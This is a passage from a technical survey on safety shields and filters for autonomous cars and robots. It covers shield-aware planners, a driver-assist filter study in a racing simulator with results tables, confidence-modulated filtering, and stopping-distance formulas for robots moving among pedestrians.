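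*SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) accounts for the shield's interventions when planning. The planner simulates several actions the other driver might take, weighted by a model of human choice, and its own car's response to each, including any override by the shield. It also updates its estimate of the driver's intentions in each simulation, so it can detect when waiting a moment would make overtaking safer. To save time, it limits the tree of simulated futures to 70 nodes. Planning takes about 60 milliseconds on average.

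In one simulation, the other driver was about to move right. The planner kept its car behind in the left lane until the way was clear, then overtook without triggering the shield. Hu and colleagues tested the planner with 50 recorded drivers in an overtaking task and 50 at an intersection, and also with simulated drivers who could react. The planner's average cost was at least 16% lower than that of one that tried to avoid collisions but did not account for the shield.

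If the predictions are wrong, the car loses time but stays as safe as before, because the same shield still checks every action. This is the main advantage over relaxing the shield. But a better plan cannot enlarge the winning region, so it does not help when the worst-case shield leaves no choice of action.

Later planners add to this approach. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (2023) describes a car that also acts to learn about the other driver's intentions, and tests the method on vehicles a tenth of full size. In *DualShield*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use one safety value function both to steer the planner away from danger and to filter its final choice. In simulated U-turns, their car was safer and more efficient than cars with other leading planners. But if no control satisfies the safety condition for every nearby car, the filter accepts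 a small violation, so the guarantee can fail when several cars are close.

### A filter for human racing drivers

When a filter assists a human driver, an abrupt intervention can confuse the driver. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter, built for a realistic racing simulator, that changes the driver's steering, throttle and braking as little as possible. It is a barrier filter with a learned value function, so its safety has been observed but not proved.

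In their study, 83 people drove for five minutes without help, for ten minutes with or without a filter depending on their group, and for another five without help. One group had the new filter, one had a filter that took over completely at the last moment, and one had none:

| Measure | New filter | Last-moment filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time it intervened | 30.3% | 19.7% |
| Average change to the driver's input | 0.184 | 0.305 |

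The average includes the time without interventions, and the scale for each control runs from −1 to 1. Drivers with the new filter had far fewer failures than drivers without a filter, mostly because they left the track less often. They felt more in control than drivers with the last-moment filter and were more satisfied than either of the other groups. Lap times did not differ significantly. Oh and colleagues warn that long-term use could make drivers rely too much on the filter and learn less.

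The number of collisions with the other car did not differ significantly between the groups. During training, Oh and colleagues chose not to treat the other car as an adversary. A hostile driver could swerve into any car alongside, so a worst-case filter would have prevented overtaking, which racing requires.

Racing alone raises a different problem, because a filter that is cautious enough for a slippery track wastes time on a dry one. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, make the filter more cautious when the driving policy receives sensor data unlike its training data. They simulated 60 laps with each filter, first with the grip that the filter assumed and then with much less:

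| Filter | Crashes, expected grip | Crashes, low grip | Lap time, low grip (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 60 | – |
| Permissive | 0 | 10 | 31.9 |
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Adjusted by confidence | 0 | 0 | 30.8 |

The confidence measure could not detect the loss of grip. Confidence fell at sharp corners, where low grip was also dangerous, because the policy had not trained on them. On a familiar icy corner, confidence would probably have stayed high and kept the filter permissive.

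### When stopping is safe

Stopping on a motorway can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Suppose a car stops in its lane just after a bend, and the next driver, travelling at 30 metres per second, first sees it from 100 metres away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, that driver hits the car at about 15 metres per second. The second driver might be at fault under a rule against hitting others from behind, even though the first car's fallback created the danger.

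The cruise control that Krasowski and colleagues use avoids this problem because it keeps the car moving with the traffic. A designer could also treat being stopped in a traffic lane as an unsafe state. The shield would then have to keep open a route to the hard shoulder or an exit.

For a slow robot among pedestrians, stopping is usually a good fallback. If the robot moves at speed $v$, reacts in $\rho$ seconds and brakes at $b$, it takes $\rho + v/b$ seconds to stop. If people approach at no more than speed $h$, the robot will be standing still before anyone touches it as long as they are at least

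$$v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} + h\left(\rho + \frac{v}{b}\right)$$

away when it starts to react. At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking of 2 metres per second squared and people walking at up to 1.6 metres per second, this distance is 1.31 metres.

The robot cannot guarantee that it will avoid all contact, because someone may walk into it after it has stopped. The unsafe state is therefore contact while the robot is moving. This weaker requirement makes it much easier to handle several people, since stopping is the right response to all of them.

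The same formula works for a robot arm if $v$ is the speed of its fastest part and $b$ is the braking it can guarantee in any position. But an arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against a table may keep the hand trapped, so it also needs a safe way to release pressure.

A running child would break the assumption about walking speed. If the child runs at 4 metres per second, the robot needs a distance of 2.75 metres, more than twice what it needs for a person walking at the assumed speed. Krasowski and colleagues recommend testing such limits against recorded movements, which other researchers have done for a model of pedestrians.

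Even this modest guarantee can make a robot freeze in a crowd. Suppose people are scattered at random, with an average of one per square metre, and the robot needs its stopping distance clear on all sides. At 1 metre per second, it could move only about 0.5% of the time. At 0.2 metres per second, the required distance falls to 35 centimetres, and it could move about two thirds of the time. A shield that can slow the robot, rather than only stop it, would therefore prevent much of the freezing.

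Creeping also gives people a chance to respond. Leung and colleagues note that a robot sometimes has to nudge forward to show what it is about to do. A robot that stands still gives no sign of where it will go, so people nearby have little reason to step aside.
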